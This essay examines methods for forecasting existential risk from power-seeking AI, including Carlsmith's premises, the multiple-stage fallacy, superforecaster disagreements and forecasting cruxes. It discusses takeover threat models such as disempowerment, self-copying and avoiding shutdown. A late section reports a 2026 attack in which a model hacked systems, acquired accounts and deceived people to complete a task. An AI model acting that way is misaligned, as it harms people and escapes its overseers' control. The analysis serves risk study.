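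By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents that plan and act, and the incentive to build stronger ones was clear. If we set the first two premises to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, his estimate becomes 9.9%. Most of the uncertainty in his original estimate came from the later premises.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith lists them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's more than 77%, a ratio of almost four million. Such a gap comes from the probabilities reviewers gave to the individual premises. Thorstad gave only 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% to disempowerment. Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated 0.5% overall, partly because he gave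 APS systems only a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070. By 2024 he was arguing that a model could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same premises. They first worked alone, then discussed their estimates as a team, and could revise them in a final round in May 2023. The table gives the medians from that round.

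| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

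The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the first four probabilities gives a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage on their figures and 14% on his, so they nearly agreed up to that point. But Carlsmith thought there was a 40% chance that such failures would go on to disempower humanity, and the superforecasters thought there was a 5% chance. If they had accepted his figure for that premise alone, their overall probability would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%, a third of his.

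One question behind this premise is whether a trillion-dollar failure would serve as a warning. Soares, who thinks the danger is much greater, discussed this with Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that few systems could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone, so the world might never get the warning. Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising his figure for disempowerment because of similar points. They also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares pointed out that COVID-19 had not led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and intense international co-operation.

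The disagreement over the last premise is of a different kind, since it is about how bad permanent disempowerment would be, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. Aschenbrenner gave the premise a 50% probability because he thought the values of uncorrected systems would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human ones. Without this premise, Carlsmith's estimate of the probability that people lose control is 5.4%, and Aschenbrenner's is 0.5%.

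### Three answers from one group

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer was 1% when they were asked directly how likely it was that all six were true. They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

Some of the fivefold gap between 0.2% and 1% may come from using medians. Suppose three people consider an argument with two premises. Ann gives them 20% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 20%, and Cal gives 20% to both. Their overall estimates are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The mismatch comes entirely from combining their answers, since each person is consistent. Individual superforecasters may also have been inconsistent, and we can't distinguish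 the two explanations using only the medians.

The 6% comes from a different question, which covers another 130 years, assumes AGI arrives and doesn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. If every catastrophe in their 1% happened in a world with AGI by then, the risk in such a world would be 1% / 0.4, or 2.5%. The longer period and broader wording would have to account for the difference between 2.5% and 6%, which is possible. Still, someone could quote any of the three figures as "what superforecasters think about AI risk", and the highest is about thirty times the lowest.

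### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%.

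Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so his victory alone doesn't prove that Silver was wrong. A better test, from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is to compare Silver's numbers with prediction markets at the point when Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while the markets gave him 74%.

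Yudkowsky blames three errors, which together make up what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

- Forecasters fail to condition on the earlier stages. Even those who know that they should do it seldom change their minds as much as they would if they had really watched those stages happen.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
- They prefer moderate probabilities. A long enough list of moderate probabilities makes anything look unlikely, which tempts a motivated sceptic to add stages.

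A small model shows how much it can matter to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he would pass each stage with a probability of 95%. Otherwise he is weak and would pass each with a probability of 40%. His chance of passing the first stage is 51%, and a forecaster who used 51% for all six stages would give him a 1.8% chance of passing them all. The correct figure is 15%, because each pass makes it more likely that he is strong. Once he has passed four stages, there is an 89% chance that he is strong and an 82% chance that he will pass the last two.

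Silver later accepted some of the blame. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing "We made a big mistake", because the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the political forecaster Sam Wang (2016) agrees about the missing model and discusses Silver's suggestion that he should have started from 10% to 12%. Six stages with a probability of 69% each give 11%. The difference between 50% and 69% looks minor at a single stage, but over six stages it multiplies the answer by about seven.

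### Carlsmith's estimate under the same test

Soares thinks that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from the fallacy. If a forecaster tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these. Soares also tested himself. His probabilities for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six steps he got 69%. He had expected the figure to fall, because he doubted that he had fully corrected for the fallacy.

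Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem. His own three-step version has probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had deliberately made the versions agree. He also restated the argument as a list of ways a catastrophe might fail to happen, and got a 95% chance of survival. But if a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, any one of them going right is enough for survival. As Soares points out, the restatement therefore has the same structure and the same bias as the original.

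A more recent estimate had five stages. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them. If it doesn't, he gave better methods a 70% chance of success. If those fail too, people have a 60% chance of noticing the danger and shutting the systems down, and there is a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway. This leaves

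0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6%. In his reply to the review, Harms accused him of all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge in the review itself, where he wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages, and that people often make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply.

An estimate labeled as conditional may not actually take the earlier steps into account. If ordinary training has failed to align an AI, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods should look less likely to work. Bentham's Bulldog gave both a 70% chance of working. Lowering the chance for better methods to 40% would double his final estimate to 5.2%. If the failure to align AI also lowered the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, the estimate would be 7.8%. He could defend his figures by arguing that better methods would fail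 for different reasons, but he would need to make that argument.

### Why people still decompose

Yudkowsky says that he has never reasoned in stages and advises others not to. He cites, as an especially bad example, an analysis by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that a frozen body could one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. He had wanted the procedure to work, so he had little motive to underestimate its chances. He accepted that it is difficult to imagine a run of surprising successes, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures.

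Kaufman defends staged estimates mainly by pointing out that businesses use them all the time. To predict how many website visitors will buy something, a company estimates how many will reach each page, and does better than it would by guessing the final figure. But the company can count last month's visitors at every stage, whereas nobody has a record of how often trillion-dollar AI failures lead to human disempowerment. The example therefore supports the method of combining estimates more than it supports anyone's estimates for the individual steps.

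Some forecasters find the method useful even without such records. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft wrote that good forecasters often break questions into steps, though the longest chain the commenter remembered using had four. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance that an alarming event will lead to something worse, for example that a quarrel will lead to war. Thinking through the stages lowers their estimates. The dispute between the two sides is partly about whether people make the same mistake about AI.

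A forecaster can't avoid the problem by refusing to break a prediction into steps. Carlsmith gives the example of predicting that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who judged this as a single story would miss how much has to happen. But anyone can also split a simple event into needless stages. Carlsmith thinks each argument has a real degree of "conjunctiveness", and that a good decomposition reveals it without adding to it.

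He also suggests that if one underlying fact would make several steps true together, the forecaster should make that fact a premise. In the Trump example, the fact might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates include a fast takeoff and general incompetence in the world's response. He doubts that everything is linked this way, because how hard alignment is has little to do with how soon AI arrives.

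### Survival as the thing that needs luck

Breaking an outcome into stages makes it look improbable, so it matters which outcome is broken down. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res, Soares lists what has to go right for humanity to survive and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

The list has about fifteen main items in three groups. The state of the world has to allow a safe way of deploying AI, and a leading developer has to know of it and have enough time to use it. Researchers have to foresee and solve every lethal problem, doing much of the work before they have a real AGI to study. Inside the developer, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody may leak the technology. If each of fifteen items had an 80% chance of holding given the others, humanity would have a 3.5% chance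 of surviving.

Soares acknowledges that this looks like the fallacy in reverse and that the items are correlated, since a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He therefore says that adding items can never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's early response to COVID-19, which included blocking private tests.

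His admission changes what the argument depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and gets each item right 98% of the time, and a 90% chance that it gets each one right only 70% of the time. The chance of survival is then 7.8%, nearly all of it from the competent case, in which humanity survives 74% of the time. Doubling the chance of competence to 20% would roughly double the chance of survival, while removing one item from the list would hardly change it. The load-bearing step is therefore the judgment about competence, and a disappointing response to a pandemic is limited evidence about how governments and companies would respond to AI.

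In a comment on Soares's post, titotal pointed out a premise missing from the list. Soares assumes that failing any item leads to ruin, which requires that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. titotal thought the probability of that was quite low. titotal also objected that Soares equates an unsolved alignment problem with an existential risk, although an AI might do things people don't want without killing anyone. If a reader thinks there is a 95% chance that something on the list will fail, but only a 60% chance that the resulting AI would defeat humanity, the chance of ruin is 57%.

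Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied to titotal with reasons to expect the AI to win. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that people can't even multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human experience at the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. These are reasons to think an AI could reason far better than people, but they are weaker evidence that it could defeat people who have armies, laboratories and other AI systems. They belong on the list, where readers could have given them a probability.

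Soares's comments on Carlsmith contain a shorter example with the same gap. He supposes that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. He presents the numbers as an illustration and doesn't endorse them. Carlsmith replied that the argument depends mostly on the claim that people need all three, which surely isn't certain. If people had a 30% chance of surviving without all three, their overall chance of survival would roughly double, to 46%.

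### Adding up routes to disaster

Multiplying the probabilities of stages can make an event look too unlikely, but counting the routes to it can cause the opposite error. Soares's title calls ruin "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many failures is enough to cause it. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft warned against concluding that an outcome must be highly likely because several paths lead to it and each is not too improbable.

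Suppose someone lists ten routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. Adding them gives 100%, but this double-counts worlds where two routes succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same event and succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. An AI might use a virus, a cyberattack or an army of robots, but each of these requires an AI with the goal of attacking people and the ability to do it. Extra weapons make such an AI more dangerous, but they don't make anyone more likely to build it.

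The bias towards moderate probabilities affects both calculations. Harms imagines someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, and who answers 99% every time because it feels reasonable. Together, these answers imply a 63% chance of doom over the century. But someone who survived the first fifty years would have learned a lot about the danger and should have changed their estimate.

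A longer list of routes is sometimes right, though. Eli Lifland makes this case in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he puts the chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true at 30%. He thinks readers picture one system or one developer and forget how many there will be. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would release one is 67%. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could win, meaning reach a stable position in which nobody releases such a system. He recommends making estimates both ways and reconciling them. Carlsmith agreed that the stable position matters, but objected that a full account of winning would also have to cover human misuse of AI, disappointing futures and risks unrelated to AI.

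### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have tested how splitting a question affects people's answers, though the questions were not about AI. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied decomposition, in which people make an estimate by multiplying several smaller ones. They expected it to help only when the quantity was extreme and uncertain. They reanalysed two published studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind and had not helped on six others. They then ran experiments with ten problems and 280 people, and again found an improvement for extreme and uncertain quantities.

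The way errors combine may explain this. Suppose a direct guess at a huge number is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but people can guess each of its three components to within a factor of two. If the errors in those three guesses are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. But if a direct guess is already within a factor of two, splitting it up this way makes the estimate worse.

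The chance of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, and many people's estimates of it are extreme, so it resembles the problems on which decomposition helped. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Someone who understates each of six probabilities by a fifth and multiplies them gets about a quarter of the right answer. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, report that decomposition had generally cut forecasting errors by 35% in earlier research. Their paper is about splitting a data series into its present level and its change, and a forecaster can check that kind of estimate against later data far more easily than an estimate for a chain of events that has never happened.

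Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same thing as "death from an accident", but in experiments people tend to judge the longer description more probable. More generally, people judge a hypothesis more probable when its parts are listed, and less probable when the parts of the alternative are listed.

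This makes counting routes especially likely to mislead. A reader who sees a detailed list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, beside the single word "survival", will probably find catastrophe more likely than before. The four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, set beside the single word "destruction", will probably have the opposite effect. Either list can shift a reader's judgment without containing any new evidence. Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, so it may help to ask in how many of a hundred similar worlds something would happen.

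### Ranges and distributions

People who don't trust single numbers can use ranges. When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into all six premises, the result varied from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were foremost. He also tried giving each premise a distribution, a weighted range of possible values, and sampling from the distributions at random. This narrowed the range, but he noted that it missed some of the correlations.

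Suppose each of six premises has a true probability of either 30% or 90%, depending on facts that nobody knows yet, with both values equally likely. The average for each premise is 60%, and multiplying six single estimates of 60% gives 4.7%.

| Treatment of the six premises | Median risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimates of 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Each is 30% or 90%, independently | 2.0% | 4.7% |
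| All are 30% or all are 90% | 0.07% or 53% | 27% |

When the premises are independent, the distribution doesn't change the average but lowers the median to 2.0%. A forecaster who reported only the median could say that the risk had more than halved once she accounted for uncertainty, although she had learned nothing. The last row has no single median, because the risk is almost zero in half of the possible worlds and 53% in the other half. Someone who has to act before learning which kind of world this is should use the average, 27%.

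Putting a distribution on each premise still leaves the problem of conditioning. Multiplying all the low estimates and then all the high ones treats the premises as perfectly correlated, while drawing each estimate separately at random treats them as independent. Carlsmith's premises are probably partly correlated, so a reader shown a smooth curve needs to know which assumption produced it.

### Estimating in both directions

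Soares and Lifland both recommend comparing an account of how a catastrophe would happen with an account of how people would survive. The following procedure does this and helps avoid the errors described above.

1. Define one outcome and one date, such as an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Survival then means only that this doesn't happen. It doesn't mean a good future.
2. Estimate the probability directly and write it down before splitting anything.
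3. List the steps to catastrophe, keeping only those that a reasonable person could doubt. For each step, imagine learning that all the earlier ones had happened and ask what else that would reveal. If one fact would make several steps likely, give it a step of its own.
4. Add the routes that skip a step, without counting any world twice.
5. List what survival requires in the same way. Then estimate the chance of surviving anyway if one of the requirements fails.
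6. Add the probabilities of catastrophe and survival. If the total isn't 100%, find the particular estimate that is responsible and reconsider it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks dangerous AI has a 90% chance of arriving by her chosen date, a 50% chance of being misaligned if it arrives, and a 30% chance of taking over if it is misaligned. Multiplying these gives 13.5%, and she adds two percentage points for other routes, for a total of 15.5%.

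She then thinks that if dangerous AI arrives, people need three things to survive: a working method of alignment (50%), its use by every leading developer (60%) and some way to stop everyone else (70%). Together these have a probability of 21%. Dangerous AI has a 90% chance of arriving, so the chance that it arrives and people survive is about 19%. Adding the 10% chance that it doesn't arrive, she gets a 29% chance of survival.

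Her two figures total about 44% because she has skipped the last part of the fifth step. They leave out the worlds in which dangerous AI arrives and at least one requirement fails, but no catastrophe follows. There is a 71% chance that dangerous AI arrives and at least one requirement fails. For her 15.5% to be right, catastrophe would have to be avoided in 78% of those cases.

She can now ask whether she believes that. If she decides that 50% is more accurate, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 36%, and she has to go back to the first list and say whether misalignment, takeover or the other routes are more likely than she had thought. If she keeps the 78%, she has to explain what would save people after their precautions had failed.

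## Whether finding the steps brings people closer to agreement

A forecaster who finds that two of her own estimates conflict can revise one of them, but when two people's estimates conflict, each may think the other should revise theirs. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether finding the disputed steps would help people agree. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

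### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

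The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and the public and regulators were taking notice. Most of this small shift may therefore have had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

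The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy stayed tiny, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not have counted. The definition explains only part of the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

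### What an answer is worth

The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each event S, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe C would be if it happened. The weight of S shows how much the answer matters but not whether S has a realistic chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated the value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change her belief:

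value = P(S) × D(P(C|S), P(C)) + (1 − P(S)) × D(P(C|not S), P(C))

D measures the distance between a new belief q and an old belief p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 1% count for much more than a move from 20.1% to 21%. To make the result easier to read, the researchers divided it by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and gives S a 35% chance. If S happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning whether S happens is worth only 2.1% of the maximum, but the concerned group's best questions scored about the same.

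Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before companies release AI systems. Each group's most valuable question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the sceptics, this was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group, it was whether five named alignment researchers would become less worried.

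### The best near-term crux

The best question for closing the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
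|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is no such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Weighting the last two gaps by a compromise probability of 22% for the finding gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. The expected reduction is larger for some pairs, including one at 23%.

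Nearly all of Blake and Yael's disagreement is about something other than this crux. The answer would have ended their disagreement if they had shared both conditional probabilities, but they share neither. Yael thinks the risk is about 20% or higher whatever the evaluators find, and Blake thinks it is about 0.2% either way. The crux has a weight of 11 points for Yael, but even if she adopted Blake's 15%, her estimate would fall only to about 21%.

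A dangerous finding would also widen the gap in percentage points, since Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael's estimate falls a little. This case may take years to confirm, because evaluators who find nothing in 2027 could still find something in the following three years.

### Where the disagreement lies

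Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that people will build very capable AI, but that claim explains almost none of this disagreement.

The groups differed over what happens next, including when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it never would. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed was 20%, compared with 4% in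 the concerned group.

The Institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups gave similar totals of 40% and 30%. A large part of the dispute is therefore about timing, but not all of it. The totals combine extinction with milder disasters, and the groups were much further apart on extinction itself. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Nobody has a record of successful thousand-year forecasts, so the similar totals may also partly reflect shared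 ignorance.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. All four concern what happens after powerful AI arrives, which fits the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's premises.

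### Trust in arguments with many steps

The groups also disagreed about how far to trust a long argument. Many sceptics thought that extinction by 2100 required a long series of things to go wrong, while concerned participants tended to think that survival required a long series of things to go right. Both groups assumed that a long series of events is unlikely to happen in full, but they applied this to opposite outcomes. The sceptics were also more likely to doubt that any theoretical argument with several steps could predict the future, and they wanted to see AI behave dangerously first.

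Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One pointed out that nobody knew whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects. If it didn't, it might be making an exception for a conclusion it already favoured. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can cite the past as evidence.

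A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. The reader added that the superforecasters had good records and little to lose by changing their minds. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.12%. That figure also depends on assumptions about deployment, robots and society's response, and the sceptics' good records come mostly from questions that resolved in under two years.

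If a reader distrusts long arguments, writing out every hidden step may make her more doubtful, because she now sees how many steps there are. It can still help her choose which step to investigate, but only if she thinks evidence about one step can also be evidence about the conclusion.

### Conditional trees

The Institute also tried to find better questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree as a simplified Bayesian network. For example, someone might have a 10% chance of catching a disease. Learning that she is vaccinated might halve this to 5%, and learning that she has also been exposed might multiply it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

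The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They built each tree in the following way.

1. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which here meant a population below 5,000.
2. She chose an early date, often 2030, and named events by then that would change her estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening.
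3. She picked one event, imagined that it had happened, and gave a new estimate.
4. She repeated this for later dates, with each event conditional on the ones before it.

A team then turned the events into 75 questions precise enough for someone to judge later. Quick forecasts narrowed these down, and eight people spent longer on the remaining questions and on ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the trees had on average nine times the value of information of the popular ones. For later dates the ratio was 11, but with so few people the difference could have been chance.

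The best tree question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Another good question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would keep large numbers of people from voting, travelling freely or using their money.

The factor of nine probably overstates the method's advantage. All eight judges were sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, and their own quick forecasts had helped select the tree questions. Nobody had selected the popular questions for what they might reveal about extinction. A single enthusiastic judge could also raise a question's average considerably, and for every question at least one judge saw little or no value in the answer. Still, most of the popular questions were about how capable AI would become, and asking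 experts what would change their minds plausibly produces more relevant questions.

A more informative question doesn't necessarily bring people closer to agreement. The question about voting and money ranked first among the 2030 questions for both the superforecasters and a small group of concerned experts. On average, a yes would multiply the superforecasters' estimates by 13.4 and the experts' by 1.9. Applying these factors to the groups' average estimates would raise the superforecasters' from 0.25% to 3.4% and the experts' from 16.8% to 32%. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement would shrink from 67 times to about ten, but measured as a difference, it would grow from about 17 percentage points to 29.

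### A map of the doom debate

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, has built a tree that anyone can fill in online. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that the team wanted a structure that people with any view could accept, so every part of it had to be a mathematical truth. At each branch it divides possible futures in two and averages the risk over them, using the same formula as for a step that may be true or false. The tree, part of a 2026 project called "Assumptions of the Doom Debate", has four branch points:

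- whether AI makes the event more likely
- whether most of the danger from AI comes from a single system or from several
- whether that single system has an internal model of the danger it is causing
- whether a system with such a model expects the danger to occur

The last branch separates an AI that intends or accepts a disaster from an AI that makes a mistake. Herrington says drawing this branch led the team to take the possibility of mistakes by well-meaning AI much more seriously.

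The website calculates how much the final probability changes when a user adjusts each number. It can also compare two people by replacing one person's answer at a single point with the other's. In Herrington's example, A puts the risk from several AIs at 10% and B puts it at 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would change by 2.2 percentage points. If B adopted A's figure, B's total would change by 2.4 points, because B gives that branch a 48% chance and A gives it 44%. Agreeing on one point can also widen the gap between the totals, for instance if the person who is more pessimistic overall was more optimistic on that point.

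Readers complained that the tree leaves out the questions they care about most. One listed the speed of takeoff, whether present alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another thought the last two branch points were irrelevant to forecasting the risk and would have asked about a treaty banning dangerous AI. Herrington replied that any shared structure will contain parts that are essential to some people and meaningless to others.

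The readers' objection is serious, because a tree can test only the steps it contains. Suppose two people agree at every branch point and both give a 40% chance to a future with a single AI that expects the danger. One thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance in that future and the other says 5%. Their totals differ by 18 percentage points, and the website will correctly trace the whole difference to that one number. But one may be thinking of a fast takeoff and the other of a government ban, and neither appears on the tree. The averaging formula works for any way of dividing the future, so its correctness isn't evidence that the division is useful.

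### The 2030 cruxes in late 2026

Events have begun to bear on some of the questions from the 2023 study.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, 2023 | Sceptics, 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds key pieces of the solution to one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Probably met |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | An AI has shown the behaviour |
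| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | Partial evidence |

The Riemann hypothesis was on the list of problems, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion in its proof. A panel would still have to decide whether this amounts to key pieces of the solution. If it does, something that both groups thought unlikely has happened, though the sceptics had given it a higher probability. By their own forecasts, this should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic at 0.12% and 0.10%.

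*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin small enough to be due to chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further and says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

The attack by Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 bears on the other two rows. Under the 2023 wording, hacking and manipulating people count as power-seeking if a system does them autonomously, and the model arguably did both. But the question also requires that the developer then try to disable or destroy the system. The attack also shows that a model will acquire accounts and deceive people to complete a task. It doesn't show that the model could copy itself and survive attempts to switch it off, and the evaluators' question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

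Sceptics said that they would respond to demonstrations like this one, but only a new survey of the same people could show whether they have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites estimates from a different group of experts, who put the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by the middle of the century. Because the group, event and dates all differ from those in the 2023 study, these figures can't show that anyone has changed their mind. They do suggest that the concerned group in that study was unusually worried even for experts, as one would expect from the way the Institute chose it. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance.

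Recent forecasting accuracy doesn't clearly favour the sceptics. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This weakens any argument that relies on superforecasters' judgment about the speed of AI progress. It is less relevant to whether AI will have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it.

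The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophic risk made by AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. An accurate forecaster that belonged to neither camp might be useful to both, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things AI has not yet been shown to do well.

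### Why the groups did not converge

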